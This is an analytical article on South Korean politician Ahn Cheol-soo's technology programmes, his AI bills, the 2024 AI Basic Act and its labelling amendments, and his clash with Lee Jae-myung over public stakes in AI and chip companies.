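# Ahn Cheol-soo on AI policy and regulation in South Korea

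## Ahn Cheol-soo's career and his technology programmes of 2017 and 2022

Ahn Cheol-soo (born 1962) is a South Korean politician who trained as a physician, wrote the antivirus program V3 and founded AhnLab, the company that sells it. He sits in the National Assembly, South Korea's single-chamber parliament, for the conservative People Power Party, and he has sought the presidency four times. Much of his recent work concerns artificial intelligence. He has introduced AI bills and warned about Korea's dependence on foreign AI models. He has also argued with Lee Jae-myung, president since June 2025, over whether the public should own part of the country's technology companies.

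Much of this rests on an older argument about whether business or the state should lead when an economy adopts a new technology. Ahn argued his side in two presidential campaigns, and in 2022 he had a chance to write it into a government's programme.

### From V3 to the National Assembly

Ahn earned his medical degree and a doctorate in physiology at Seoul National University and held a senior post at Dankook University's medical college by the age of 27. He programmed as a hobby. When a virus spreading through Korean computers reached his own, he studied its code to learn how it worked and wrote a program to remove it. He gave the program away under the name Vaccine, and it grew into V3.

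After serving as a navy doctor, Ahn left medicine and founded AhnLab in March 1995. The company struggled for several years. McAfee, its American competitor, offered $10 million for it, and Ahn refused because employees would have lost their jobs and a foreign firm might have come to dominate the Korean market. The main source for this story is Ahn himself, who told it on a television talk show in June 2009, more than ten years later. AhnLab began to make money in 1999, when the CIH virus led Korean users to look for protection, and it later became the country's largest computer security company. Ahn stepped down as chief executive in 2005 and as chairman in 2012. He is still the largest shareholder, so he could benefit financially from the lighter rules he argues for on Korean technology firms.

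He also has a master's degree in engineering and an executive MBA from the University of Pennsylvania. He was still using his connection to the university politically when he pointed out in Korea JoongAng Daily's *PPP candidate Ahn Cheol-soo touts science background* (2025) that Donald Trump and Elon Musk had studied there too. From 2008 he taught at KAIST, Korea's leading science and technology university, and in 2011 he became dean of a graduate school at Seoul National University. He left that post in September 2012 to run for president.

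Ahn has changed parties often enough that a list helps.

| Date | Contest | Party | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | Presidency | Independent | Withdrew in favour of Moon Jae-in |
| April 2013 | National Assembly by-election, Seoul | Independent | Won with 60.5% |
| April 2016 | National Assembly, Seoul | People's Party | Won with 52.3% |
| May 2017 | Presidency | People's Party | Third with 21.4% |
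| June 2018 | Mayor of Seoul | Bareunmirae Party | Third with 19.6% |
| March 2021 | Mayor of Seoul | People's Party (second of that name) | Withdrew in favour of Oh Se-hoon |
| March 2022 | Presidency | People's Party (second of that name) | Withdrew in favour of Yoon Suk Yeol |
| June 2022 | National Assembly by-election, Seongnam | People Power Party | Won with 62.5% |
| April 2024 | National Assembly, Seongnam | People Power Party | Won with 53.3% |
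| April 2025 | People Power Party presidential primary | People Power Party | Lost in the penultimate round |

In 2014 Ahn merged his supporters into the New Politics Alliance for Democracy, the forerunner of today's Democratic Party. He fell out with Moon, who had become its leader, and left in December 2015. The People's Party, which he co-founded the next month, won 38 seats in 2016 and held the balance of power. It ended in a merger in 2018, and Ahn started another party under the old name in 2020. On 3 March 2022, six days before the presidential election, he was polling at about 10% when he withdrew and endorsed Yoon, the conservative candidate. Their parties announced a merger on 18 April. The alliance did not last. In December 2024, after Yoon had declared martial law, Ahn was one of very few People Power Party members to vote for his impeachment.

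Since 2022, Ahn has worked as a lawmaker without a ministry, and his main tool is the member's bill. Such a bill needs the signatures of at least ten members. A standing committee then examines it, and the Legislation and Judiciary Committee reviews it. If a majority in the full Assembly passes the bill, it goes to the president to promulgate. Any bill still pending when the Assembly's four-year term ends lapses and must be reintroduced if its sponsor wants to continue.

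### The "fourth industrial revolution" of 2017

In early 2017, while President Park Geun-hye was suspended from office and an early election looked likely, Ahn addressed the National Assembly for the People's Party. He described "five cliffs" facing the country: weak exports, slowing consumption, youth unemployment, a shrinking population and diplomatic trouble. Much of the speech dealt with schooling and the "fourth industrial revolution", a phrase that Klaus Schwab of the World Economic Forum had popularised the year before. The Korea Post's *Presidential candidate of the liberal People's Party* describes this revolution as the convergence of new technologies such as big data, artificial intelligence and virtual reality.

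Moon, then well ahead in the polls, had called for a government-led drive to meet this change. Ahn said business had to lead instead, with the government "playing a supporting role", because state leadership had already taken away the private sector's autonomy and discouraged people from trying anything new. The Korea Post's account includes no example or figure to support this claim, which is a strong one to make about a country whose large industrial companies grew up under heavy state direction.

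Ahn wanted the government to train people, keep competition between firms fair and protect intellectual property. He put schools first. He proposed bringing kindergarten into the public education system and letting pupils start university or work a year earlier, because he thought Korea would need more creative people to compete for future industries and jobs.

At the time of the speech Ahn was fourth in a Realmeter poll with 10.9%, against 31.2% for Moon. He briefly overtook Moon in the spring, then did badly in the television debates and came third in the May election with just under seven million votes.

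Right after his inauguration, Moon set up a Presidential Committee on the Fourth Industrial Revolution, which picked data, networks and AI as the industries to back. His government followed with an AI research strategy in 2018 and the Government of Korea's *Korea National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2019* (2019), in which Moon promised that the state would use and support AI "at every opportunity". This was close to the opposite of what Ahn had asked for. The strategy is the government's description of its own merits, so it cannot establish whether the state's lead helped or got in the way.

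Ahn still held this view in 2020. On 23 January, four days after returning from a long stay abroad, he visited the AI graduate school at KAIST. According to Lim's article *Ahn Cheol-soo* in the newspaper Asia Economy, he called it outdated for the government to decide the direction of technology, and said that it should stop pulling the cart from the front and start pushing from behind. (The English version has him attacking "nationalism", but from the context he clearly meant statism.) He said that the Chinese company Baidu planned to train about 100,000 AI engineers in three years, while Seoul National University trained 60 people and the whole of Korea about 450 a year. He wanted the government to invest actively in training 100,000 skilled people for the fourth industrial revolution.

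### The "5-5-5" plan

By the next presidential campaign, Ahn was presenting himself as the science candidate. His first pledge, on 4 November 2021, was the "5-5-5" growth plan. According to Park's *Ahn Cheol-soo Announces First Pledge*, the three fives were five "super-gap" technologies, five world-leading companies and a place among the world's top five economies. A super-gap technology is one in which a country is so far ahead that competitors cannot catch up. Ahn's five were displays, rechargeable batteries, small modular nuclear reactors, hydrogen energy and biotechnology.

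AI was not on the list. That was a defensible choice a year before ChatGPT, since Korean companies were already strong in displays and batteries. But its absence means the plan was a general programme for industry and science, and it would be a mistake to read it as an AI policy.

Ahn wanted a deputy prime minister for science and technology, a National Future Strategy Committee chaired by the president, and a business-led council. He promised a 2 trillion won fund, 500,000 trained specialists in the five fields, and research spending of 5% of GDP. (Park's English text has "GDP per capita", presumably a mistake.) He estimated that reaching the top five would realistically take ten years, twice a president's single term, so he called for an agreement between the parties that would outlast his presidency.

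He also wanted "negative" regulation, in which the law lists what is forbidden and allows everything else. Under a positive system, companies may do only what the law lists, so a firm with a new kind of product has to wait for the law to change. Ahn proposed abolishing rules on new industries except where life or safety was at stake. That exception was the closest the plan came to a principle for handling dangerous technology, and he did not develop it.

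These plans are hard to reconcile with the image of a cart that the government only pushes. A state that names the five technologies, funds them and puts the president at the head of the strategy committee has considerable influence over where the cart goes. Ahn would probably answer that companies still decide what to build and the state removes obstacles. On this reading, he seems to have objected to Moon's approach more because of official control over how firms work than because the government chose national priorities, which he was ready to do himself.

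His rivals had versions of their own, and on 16 December 2021 Ahn and three of them set out their plans at a conference of the same presidential committee that Moon had founded. Cha (2021), in *Four Presidential Candidates' Four Unique 'Digital Transformation' Strategies*, recorded how far apart they were on the role of the state:

- Lee Jae-myung, the Democratic Party's candidate, promised a million digital specialists and wanted to turn the state-owned Korea Development Bank into a venture investor on the model of Temasek, Singapore's state investment company.
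- Yoon wanted to break down regulatory barriers and move control over data out of the government's hands and towards the private sector.
- Sim Sang-jung of the left-wing Justice Party preferred research to deregulation as the way to limit technology's side effects, and wanted support for algorithms that people can explain.
- Ahn spoke mostly about power between states. Countries that dominate networks and platforms would dominate the rest, he said, and a nation at play in a "digital playground" that its competitors had built was like the Monkey King in the palm of the Buddha, who runs as far as he can and never leaves the hand.

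On 11 January 2022 Lee announced his own "555" growth pledge, and the next day Ahn accused him of copying. Judging by the dates, Ahn's pledge came first. Park, in *Ahn Cheol-soo*, also found that Lee had proposed a deputy prime minister for science innovation in December, a month after Ahn. This does not prove that Lee copied him, and the showpiece of Lee's science programme was a moon landing, while Ahn's was deregulation. In his lecture on 12 January, Ahn also proposed doubling the number of researchers from 500,000 to a million and having auditors of state-funded research judge how the work was done instead of whether it succeeded.

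### The transition committee of 2022

Yoon won the election on 9 March 2022, and Ahn became chair of the 20th Presidential Transition Committee (제20대 대통령직인수위원회), the body that prepared the incoming president's programme. The committee opened on 18 March and disbanded on 6 May. Its white paper, *겸손하게 국민의 뜻을 받들겠습니다* (*We Will Humbly Uphold the Will of the People*), came out in June with Ahn as publisher.

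Ahn's own ideas are easiest to find in the chair's foreword. It calls for an end to the state-run economy, for negative regulation, and for a powerful body to carry out these changes. It also says that auditors should look at the research process and spare honest researchers whose projects fail, and that Korea should become the fifth economic power by building world-class companies on super-gap technologies. This last goal matches the 5-5-5 plan, except that the foreword doesn't specify five companies or five technologies.

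Many people wrote the list of tasks in the body of the white paper, so it is harder to attribute to Ahn. One of its six national goals is an economy that the private sector pulls and the government pushes, which closely resembles the cart Ahn described at KAIST. But Yoon had also campaigned against regulatory barriers, so the phrase would have suited either camp and may not have come from Ahn. Task 16, on regulation, introduces the negative system for future industries, a policy on which the two men's programmes overlapped.

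The plan for digital government looks more like Yoon's idea than Ahn's. Task 11 promised a "digital platform government" that would connect all public data, offer people services before they ask for them, stop requiring citizens to attach supporting documents to applications, and use AI and data analysis to predict the effects of policies. A joint committee of officials and outsiders was to run it. The plan fits what Yoon had said about data in December 2021, and Ahn's 5-5-5 plan contains nothing comparable.

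The committee's AI plans went well beyond anything Ahn had promised. Task 24 lists AI in its title beside chips and batteries, but its measures concern chips, batteries, displays, robots and energy. Task 77 contains the main AI measures, which are large and risky AI research projects, support for AI chips, computing facilities for universities and small companies, and the use of AI in disaster safety, education and welfare. The target was to make Korea one of the world's top three AI countries by 2027. Under task 81, the committee also promised a million digital specialists by the same year. That figure had been in Lee's programme, while Ahn's had called for a million researchers.

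홍, 홍 and 심 (2022), researchers at the state electronics institute ETRI, analysed the Yoon government's technology agenda in *新정부 ICT 및 과학기술 분야 국정과제 분석*. They counted ten core tasks on information technology and science, compared with four under Moon and seven under Park Geun-hye, and found that Yoon's ten included some or all of the earlier governments' tasks. Ministries carry their projects from one president to the next, and a transition committee with seven weeks to work will inherit many of them.

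The committee presented 110 tasks to Yoon on 3 May. The final list, which the new government issued under its own name, 윤석열정부 (the Yoon Suk Yeol government), had 120 and kept the goal of a business-led economy. Two later steps closely match the committee's agenda. The government created a Presidential Committee of Digital Platform Government, with 30 members from the public and private sectors, according to the World Economic Forum's *Digital Platform Government*. On 26 September 2024, Yoon opened a Presidential Committee on AI, again with the aim of reaching the top three, according to the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Declaration of a "National All-Out Effort" by the Public and Private Sectors* (2024). Creating these committees does not show that the goals were met, and Moon had used much the same instrument in 2017. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office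 in April 2025, well before the 2027 deadline.

Ahn had little part in carrying any of this out. On 8 May 2022, two days before Yoon's inauguration, he announced that he was standing for the Assembly seat in Seongnam. In his next list of five super-gap industries, for the April 2025 primary, he put AI first, followed by semiconductors, future mobility, biotechnology and Korean service industries, according to Asia Economy's *Ahn Cheol-soo*. Biotechnology was the only industry kept from his 2021 list.

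## His bills and Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea already had a general AI law by the time Ahn put AI at the top of his list of industries. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Ahn sponsored one of the bills that led to it. He now argues that AI law should do more to promote industry, and in July 2026 he introduced an amendment on how companies label AI-made content.

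### What the Act contains

The Act consolidates 19 bills, according to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Members of both main parties had introduced them, and the Assembly's Science, ICT, Broadcasting and Communications Committee merged them into one text. Its review subcommittee approved that text on 21 November 2024, and the Legislation and Judiciary Committee approved it on 17 December.

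Much of the Act supports AI development. The Ministry of Science and ICT's announcement of the vote (2024) lists help with research, training data and data centres, together with a national AI committee and an AI safety institute. The rest places duties on AI businesses. "High-impact AI" means systems that can significantly affect or endanger human life, physical safety or basic rights. A business must check in advance whether its system is high-impact and, if so, meet extra safety duties. A business that offers generative AI, or a product built on it, must also label the output as AI-made.

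The Act exempts AI for defence and national security, and a presidential decree defines the exemption's scope. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* reports an objection from Kim Yong-min of the Democratic Party, who said the exemption could cover almost anything. He pointed out that lawmakers' locations had been tracked during the martial law crisis two weeks earlier. The science minister, Yoo Sang-im, answered that later laws could deal with defence.

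The Act bans no uses of AI. The committee dropped a category of "prohibited AI" because industry feared excessive regulation, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act and Mobile Phone Subsidy Law Abolition Bill*. In *Latest Legislative Trends in Korea Regarding AI* (2024), the law firm Lee & Ko reviewed the 11 bills pending in October 2024 and found a ban in only one, by Kwon Chil-seung of the Democratic Party. His bill left the types of banned AI to a decree and allowed exceptions for purposes such as finding missing children or stopping an imminent terrorist attack.

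Lawmakers amended the Act before it took effect, and the government promulgated the amended text on 20 January 2026, two days before the start date (Korea Legislation Research Institute, KLRI, 2026). Further provisions took effect on 21 July, according to *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* in the newspaper 이데일리 (Edaily, 2026). They require public bodies to consider AI products first when buying, and the state to help groups at a disadvantage in using AI.

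### Was Ahn the first?

Ahn discussed the Act in a 28 July 2026 interview with The Asia Business Daily, *Interview with Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party* (2026). He said he had been the first to sponsor a comprehensive AI bill in the 21st National Assembly, which sat from May 2020 to May 2024.

The dates count against Ahn, who entered that Assembly only in June 2022, when other members had been introducing AI bills since 2020. *A Tough Balancing Act* (Park, Cho and Lim, 2024) describes two from 2021 that look comprehensive by any ordinary standard. Nearly three quarters of the first, dated 19 July, dealt with developing and using AI. Under it, developers had to "endeavor" to make AI trustworthy but faced no sanctions if they didn't. The second, dated 24 November, was much tougher, with specific duties for developers and operators, a category of high-risk AI, and rights for the people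 who used such systems.

By 14 February 2023, a merged bill had passed at committee stage, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Introduced Act Fostering the AI Industry*. It combined earlier proposals, let companies develop AI without prior government approval, and set requirements for high-risk systems. Another bill, which aimed to regulate AI comprehensively, followed two weeks later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Responsibility Act*.

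Ahn's bill was most likely the 인공지능 책임 및 규제법안 (AI Responsibility and Regulation Bill) of August 2023. A blog editorial, *Is South Korea interested in artificial intelligence at the national level?*, lists it first among twelve AI bills from the 21st Assembly. The list appears to run from newest to oldest, so if the bill is Ahn's, it was probably the last of the twelve to be introduced. All twelve lapsed when the Assembly's term ended.

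Ahn does seem to have introduced the first AI bill in the next Assembly, the 22nd. His second bill, number 2200053, was the 53rd bill of any kind in the term that opened on 30 May 2024, while the next AI bill among the 11 was number 2200543. He or the AI translation of the interview may have mixed up the two Assemblies, but a simple slip isn't very likely, because in the same answer he separately mentions the 22nd Assembly as the one that passed the Act.

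### The bill of 2024

The second bill was called 인공지능 산업 육성 및 신뢰 확보에 관한 법률안, or the Bill on Fostering the AI Industry and Securing Trust. If the first bill was the one about "responsibility and regulation", the new title suggests that Ahn had moved towards promoting the industry, though a title is weak evidence. The closest thing to an explanation is his remark two years later that Korea was a latecomer.

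Four civil society organisations, including the lawyers' group Minbyun, compared Ahn's bill with the ten others in *인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서* (*Civil Society Opinion on the AI Bills*, 2024). Readers can see from this comparison how close his bill was to the eventual law.

| Subject | Ahn's bill of 2024 | AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | None | None |
| Systems with extra duties | AI in listed "high-risk areas", such as energy, health care and hiring | "High-impact AI" |
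| Generative AI | Notice to users and a label | Notice to users and a label |
| Very large models | No separate duty | Duties tied to a computing threshold |
| Enforcement | No penalty for neglecting the high-risk duties | Ministry may investigate suspected breaches |
| New institutions | Include a presidential AI committee, a safety institute and an industry association | Include a presidential AI committee and a safety institute |

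On most points this was an ordinary bill for its time. It would have required a business working in a high-risk area to manage risks, keep documents, protect users and put a human in charge of oversight. The business would also have had to explain the system's results, but only as far as technically possible. Seven other bills listed much the same duties.

Ahn's bill went further than most in a few places. Most bills treated the processing of faces and fingerprints as high-risk only in criminal investigations and arrests, while his treated it as high-risk generally. His also added credit ratings and digital medical devices to the high-risk category. It was one of three bills whose basic principles included non-discrimination and transparency. It was also one of three that distinguished businesses that develop AI from those that use it to provide a service. The Act adopted that distinction,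 and his 2026 amendment depends on it.

Only Ahn and Jeong Jeom-sig, also of the People Power Party, proposed the safety institute. The civil society groups welcomed it but were less happy with Ahn's industry association, which they expected to become a state-supported lobby. Jeong also wanted companies that train generative AI above a certain amount of computing power to assess and reduce the AI's risks throughout its life. Ahn's bill did not include this requirement, although it is the kind of rule that applies to the most capable models.

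### The lost race with the EU

Ahn also regrets that Korea didn't pass the world's first general AI law. He blames disputes over broadcasting, which is handled by the same committee as science, and says Korea could have passed its law before the European Union if the Assembly had moved slightly faster.

The European Parliament passed the EU's AI Act in March 2024 and the Council gave final approval in May, according to 안, 박 and 장 of Korea's Software Policy & Research Institute. Korea's merged bill had got through its committee stage more than a year earlier, so Korea would have been first if the Assembly had passed it in 2023.

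It is harder to say whether broadcasting was the reason. Ahn's party was on one side of those disputes, so he is hardly a neutral witness. The AI bill itself also had opponents. According to the civil society opinion, lawmakers deleted the bill's principle of "allow first, regulate later" after civil society groups objected. APC, an international network of organisations working on internet rights, also reported that Korean groups wanted a law on AI risks but objected to the bill then before the Assembly. Disagreement over the bill's content would have taken time in any committee. And if Ahn's own bill dates from August 2023, he was rather late in proposing one himself.

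His remedy is to split the committee in two, one for science and technology and one for broadcasting and communications, even if the total budget and staff stay the same. This would cost little and might well help. But the combined committee moved quickly in 2024. It held a hearing on 24 September, the two parties' policy chiefs agreed on 13 November that the law should pass, and the subcommittee approved it on 21 November, the same afternoon it approved the repeal of a law on mobile phone subsidies. Agreement between the parties seems to have mattered more than how the Assembly divides its committees, and a new science committee would still need that agreement.

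### More promotion, and a new version every year

Ahn accepts that the law needs rules for what he calls "fundamental risks". Beyond that, he told The Asia Business Daily, the Assembly should lean towards promotion rather than seek a "mechanical balance" between promotion and regulation. He argues that Korea is far behind the United States and China in talent and capital, and that a latecomer would struggle to compete under the same strict rules as the leaders. This position is close to the "negative" regulation of his 5-5-5 plan. He also criticized the government's sovereign AI policy and the lack of a presidential chief for science as a whole.

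The United States, however, has no general AI law like Korea's or the EU's. The strict rules he has in mind must therefore be mainly the EU's, but the EU isn't one of the two leaders he names in his comparison. His argument would be stronger as a warning against copying Europe.

Industry had made a similar case before the Act passed. Bae Kyung-hoon, then director of LG AI Research, called for a minimal set of standards at the September 2024 hearing, according to The Korea Times' *First public hearing on AI law held in National Assembly* (2024). Bae later became Lee Jae-myung's science minister, so sympathy for light rules extends beyond Ahn's political camp.

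The most detailed criticism of the Act's duties comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that generally favours light regulation of technology. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) praises the promotion measures and calls the regulatory ones "blunt". In the Korean edition, ITIF argues that the computing threshold, labelling duty and high-impact category mostly create paperwork, and that companies would spend money on reports without becoming more accountable for what their systems do.

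The civil society groups also think that the definition of AI is too broad, and in 2024 they too complained that the proposed duties would achieve very little. But they wanted the Assembly to make the duties specific and attach penalties. Without penalties, they argued, businesses would feel no pressure to comply. They also noted that nearly all the bills left out people who never use an AI system but are affected by its decisions, such as someone whose welfare claim it rejects. Only one of the 11 bills gave even users a right to an explanation or to object.

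They also answered the argument that it was too early to regulate. Their examples included an industrial robot that crushed a worker to death in November 2023 after mistaking him for a box, and a bank that dismissed 240 call-centre staff at once after introducing an AI service. The robot is the better example, since safety duties could plausibly have made a difference there, while none of the bills would have stopped the dismissals.

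양 (2025), in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, a study of the Act and social security, describes the Act as a mixture of the European and American approaches that already leans towards promoting industry. Ahn is therefore asking for it to lean further in that direction, and he would need to show that the remaining duties hold Korean companies back. In the interview he gives no example of a company or product that these duties have stopped.

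He wants the Assembly to review and revise the Act at least once a year, because the ranking of companies and technologies can change within six months. Members introduced nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026 alone, according to the journalist 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. A fixed yearly review could force the committee to deal with such bills together instead of letting them pile up. But companies would have to plan around rules that might change every year, and many are still trying to understand the first version.

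### Who should label an AI image?

The ministry runs a help desk for businesses with questions about the Act. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026) reports that the desk had received 461 online enquiries by September 2026. Of these, 212 were about the transparency duties, which include labelling, and 117 were about whether a system counted as high-impact AI. Together, these two topics made up about 70% of the enquiries.

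These figures are evidence of confusion, not of excessive regulation. Sun Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, told 조 that the meaning of a "significant" impact depends on one's point of view. He wanted binding rules to define it and give businesses certainty. That would require more detailed law, which would be hard to reconcile with a yearly rewrite.

Ahn has proposed a specific change on labelling. Suppose a small Korean company runs an app for making pictures, using a larger developer's image model. A user asks for a flooded street in Seoul, gets a realistic picture and posts it through the app.

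Both companies are AI businesses under the Act. *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026), by the law firm Shin & Kim, lists OpenAI and Naver as typical developers and Wrtn Technologies, which offers a writing service built on AI models, as an example of a service business. Someone who only uses an AI tool to make content is a user and has no labelling duty. So one of the companies should mark the flooded street, but the Act doesn't specify which one or what sort of mark to use.

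The ministry's guidelines fill part of this gap. They let a business choose between a visible mark and an invisible one that only a machine can read. If it chooses the invisible mark, it must also tell people at least once, in text or by voice, that AI made the content. Companies complain that this removes most of the reason to choose the invisible mark. A small app company may also be unable to add an invisible mark because it doesn't control the model.

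Ahn's amendment would require the developer to embed invisible, machine-readable data in a picture when the model creates it, and the app company to show a label that people can recognise. Ahn said the bill's purpose was to keep either company from leaving the work to the other. A legal specialist who spoke to 조 also thought it more efficient for developers to embed the data, since they have the technical means.

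This division of labour is sensible, but it reduces regulation only a little. The app company would no longer have to deal with invisible marks, but it would lose the choice between the two methods, and the developer would have a firm technical duty. Someone determined to deceive could still crop out the label and take a screenshot to remove the embedded data. The two marks would mainly help in the ordinary case, when people share a picture without trying to hide where it came from.

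The sources differ by a day on when Ahn introduced the bill. 안 gives 26 July 2026, while Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending AI Basic Act including provisions on differentiated generative artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 27 July for a bill with the same content but does not name its sponsor. The 26th was a Sunday, so the 27th is more likely. On 28 September a bill making this division was still under examination in committee. Ahn's other AI bill of that summer, a tax credit for young people's AI subscriptions, does not amend the Act. 이데일리's *챗GPT 이용료도 세액공제"…안철수, 청년 AI 지원 나선다* (2026) reported it on 25 August.

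Kim Woo-young of the Democratic Party would loosen the labelling duty more than Ahn would. His bill of 8 July would exempt AI that only assists with standard editing, or that doesn't substantially change the user's material or its meaning. He told 박 (2026), in *생성형AI 표시 의무 일부 완화"...김우영 의원, AI기본법 개정안 발의*, that people shouldn't be able to hide their use of AI, but that a uniform duty doesn't fit the reality of creative work. If the app's user had only corrected the colours in her own photograph, nobody would have to label it under Kim's bill, while Ahn's division of duties wouldn't determine whether the photograph needed a label.

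The weak point in Kim's bill is that the simple editing he wants to protect includes generating a background, which can put a real person somewhere she has never been. Since either condition is enough for an exemption, a company could argue that the new background was only standard editing, even though it completely changed the picture's meaning. The two bills are compatible, and the committee could combine them if it tightened this exception.

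### Dangerous models

Some other amendments deal with more serious risks than a missing label. Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party wants businesses to set limits in advance on what AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) may do. On 3 August Kim Sung-won, of Ahn's own party, proposed letting the state designate and manage AI models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. He argued that powerful new models had made such threats real and that the Act had only general provisions to address them. This is quite a change from his 2024 bill, which included the principle of allowing AI first and regulating it later.

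Ahn's 2026 amendment has nothing comparable. His support for a safety institute in 2024 shows that he saw a need for the state to study AI risks, but studying a model gives the state no power over its developer. In the July interview he didn't say which "fundamental risks" he had in mind or discuss people losing control of AI or a slowdown in its development. He wanted the Assembly to move faster so that the law would not hold innovation back.

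## How far the state should own or direct AI and chip companies

Ahn has been much more critical of the state owning technology companies, or telling them where to build, than of the AI Basic Act. He had argued since 2017 that business should lead, and from March 2025 his main opponent on this was Lee Jae-myung, then leader of the opposition Democratic Party, who soon became president.

### The "Korean Nvidia"

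On 2 March 2025 Lee discussed AI with a panel of experts on a YouTube channel run by his party's think tank. He asked them to imagine Korea had a company like Nvidia, the American firm whose chips most AI developers use. If private shareholders held 70% of it and the public 30%, he said, the country might not have to rely so much on taxes. The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Jae-myung "If a company like Nvidia emerges* reports that he wanted the money for the "basic society" he has long promoted, in which the community guarantees everyone's basic living. He expected AI to raise productivity enormously, and thought everyone could share the gain if the public owned part of it.

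This was a thought experiment, and Lee didn't explain how the public would get its shares. On 6 March, his party announced a 50 trillion won (about $34 billion) fund to invest in strategic industries, with money from citizens, companies, the government and pension funds. The newspaper columnist Ha writes in *When Nvidia meets 'K-politicians'* that Lee spoke the next day of the public making the initial investment in a new company and taking a solid stake.

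Ahn thought the idea showed ignorance of how start-ups grow. By 5 March he was asking whether Lee thought Nvidia was a machine for making *bungeoppang*, the fish-shaped buns that Korean street vendors make in moulds. He also posted a calculation on Facebook, which the Korea Herald journalist Ahn Sung-mi (2025) reported in *K-Nvidia*. Nvidia was worth $3 trillion, so a third of it came to 1,450 trillion won, more than the whole National Pension Service. He wrote that dividing that much among all citizens was "fiscally impossible", even if Nvidia were a state company.

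Lee had said 30%, not a third, which brings the figure down to about 1,305 trillion won. The bigger problem is that Ahn treats the value of the stake as an amount the public would have to pay. If the public already owned the shares, it could divide them up without raising that money. It would need that much only to buy into a company that was already huge, and on 7 March Lee was talking about taking a stake at the start.

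A better objection is that the shares would pay very little in dividends. Ahn Sung-mi put Nvidia's dividend at 0.03% of its share price and Korea's 2024 tax revenue at 336.5 trillion won. At those figures, the public's 30% would earn roughly 390 billion won a year, which is about 0.1% of tax revenue, or some 7,500 won ($5) per person. At the much higher dividend rate of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, it would earn about 5% or 6% of tax revenue. The state could instead sell the shares for a one-time sum worth nearly four years of tax revenue.

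Keeping 30% is also difficult. In a hypothetical example, the state pays 30 billion won for 30% of a new company and the founders keep 70%. The company then raises money three times, and each time the new shares make up 20% of the enlarged company.

| Stage | Value of the company | Founders' stake | State's stake if it buys no more | State's cost to stay at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding | 100 billion won | 70% | 30% | 30 billion won |
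| First round | 1 trillion won | 56% | 24% | 60 billion won |
| Second round | 10 trillion won | 44.8% | 19.2% | 600 billion won |
| Third round | 100 trillion won | 35.8% | 15.4% | 6 trillion won |

If the state pays to keep its 30% stake, the founders are no worse off than with any other investor, but taxpayers have to put in another 6.66 trillion won over the three rounds, 222 times their original stake. If a law instead gave the state 30% of the finished company, the other shareholders would lose 30 trillion won. Lee Jun-seok, a lawmaker from a small conservative party, attacked this second version when he asked why anyone would do business in a country that took 30% of a successful company's shares on top of its taxes. Lee Jae-myung's remarks on 2 March could be read that way, but on 7 March he described an investment that the state pays for.

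Lee's main reply, on 5 March, was that TSMC had begun with a 48% government stake, so he couldn't see why Korea should stay out of such industries. He was right about the figure. Taiwan's government helped found the company in 1987, and TSMC is good evidence that a state can be a useful first investor in a chip company. But the government's holding has since fallen to about 6.4%, so the example gives little support to a permanent 30% share. The 6.4% stake was worth some $57 billion in March 2025 and paid about $940 million a year in dividends, while Korea collected around 250 times that amount in tax.

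Lee's party also cited Posco, the steelmaker that the Korean state founded in 1968 and had fully sold by 2000. This example has the same weakness. But public investment in chips was not a fringe idea. In December 2024 the National Academy of Engineering of Korea had proposed a government-backed chip manufacturer modelled on TSMC, at a cost of about 20 trillion won.

### The debate that Lee proposed

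On 5 March, Lee also challenged the People Power Party to a public debate, without naming an opponent. Ahn, who chaired the party's special committee on making Korea one of the top three AI powers, accepted the same day. He left the time and place to Lee, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ahn Cheol-soo Accepts Lee Jae-myung's AI Debate Proposal*.

On 19 March Ahn complained that he had heard nothing back and that Lee planned to talk to the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari instead. The claim that Lee never replied is Ahn's own, but he was right that Lee had proposed the debate. He weakened a fair complaint by mocking how Lee had behaved after a man stabbed him in the neck in Busan in 2024. According to The Asia Business Daily, Ahn wrote in the post that Lee had lain down "as if dead", while Donald Trump had shouted "Fight" after being shot.

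Ahn repeated the invitation on 14 April, again without result. On 25 April he arranged a debate on AI with Lee Jun-seok, who had been praising Ahn's knowledge of science for days. The two were old rivals, but they agreed about the Korean Nvidia, so it could not replace the debate Ahn had wanted.

### The primary of April 2025

Yoon's removal from office led to an election on 3 June. Ahn ran in the People Power Party primary and put AI first among his five industries. Lee opened his campaign on 14 April by visiting FuriosaAI, a Korean designer of AI chips, and promising an era of 100 trillion won in AI investment. He also promised at least 50,000 graphics processors, the chips that train AI models, and a "Korean ChatGPT" that everyone could use for free.

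Ahn called this "K-NVIDIA Season 2" the same day. In a post that The Asia Business Daily quoted, he wrote that when politicians don't understand AI, all they can shout is "public, free, and unconditional investment". His best example was a food delivery app that Gyeonggi Province had launched while Lee was its governor, to spare restaurants the fees of private apps. Ahn had said at the time that the government should prevent monopolies and leave making apps to companies. He now wrote that the public app had failed because it was inconvenient and uncompetitive. The example is a fair warning about governments running consumer products, though one bad app doesn't prove that a state-backed chatbot would fail too.

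Lee's pledge of 100 trillion won was easier to criticize for its size. The government had just doubled its AI budget for 2025, to 3.6 trillion won. Spreading the pledge over a five-year term would take 20 trillion a year, more than five times as much. Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI takes center stage as candidates unveil plans* (2025) cites experts who doubted that a president could spend even half of the 100 trillion in one term without a realistic source of funds. Moon Jeong-hoon, an industrial engineer at Yonsei University, said much of the money would have to come from private and foreign sources.

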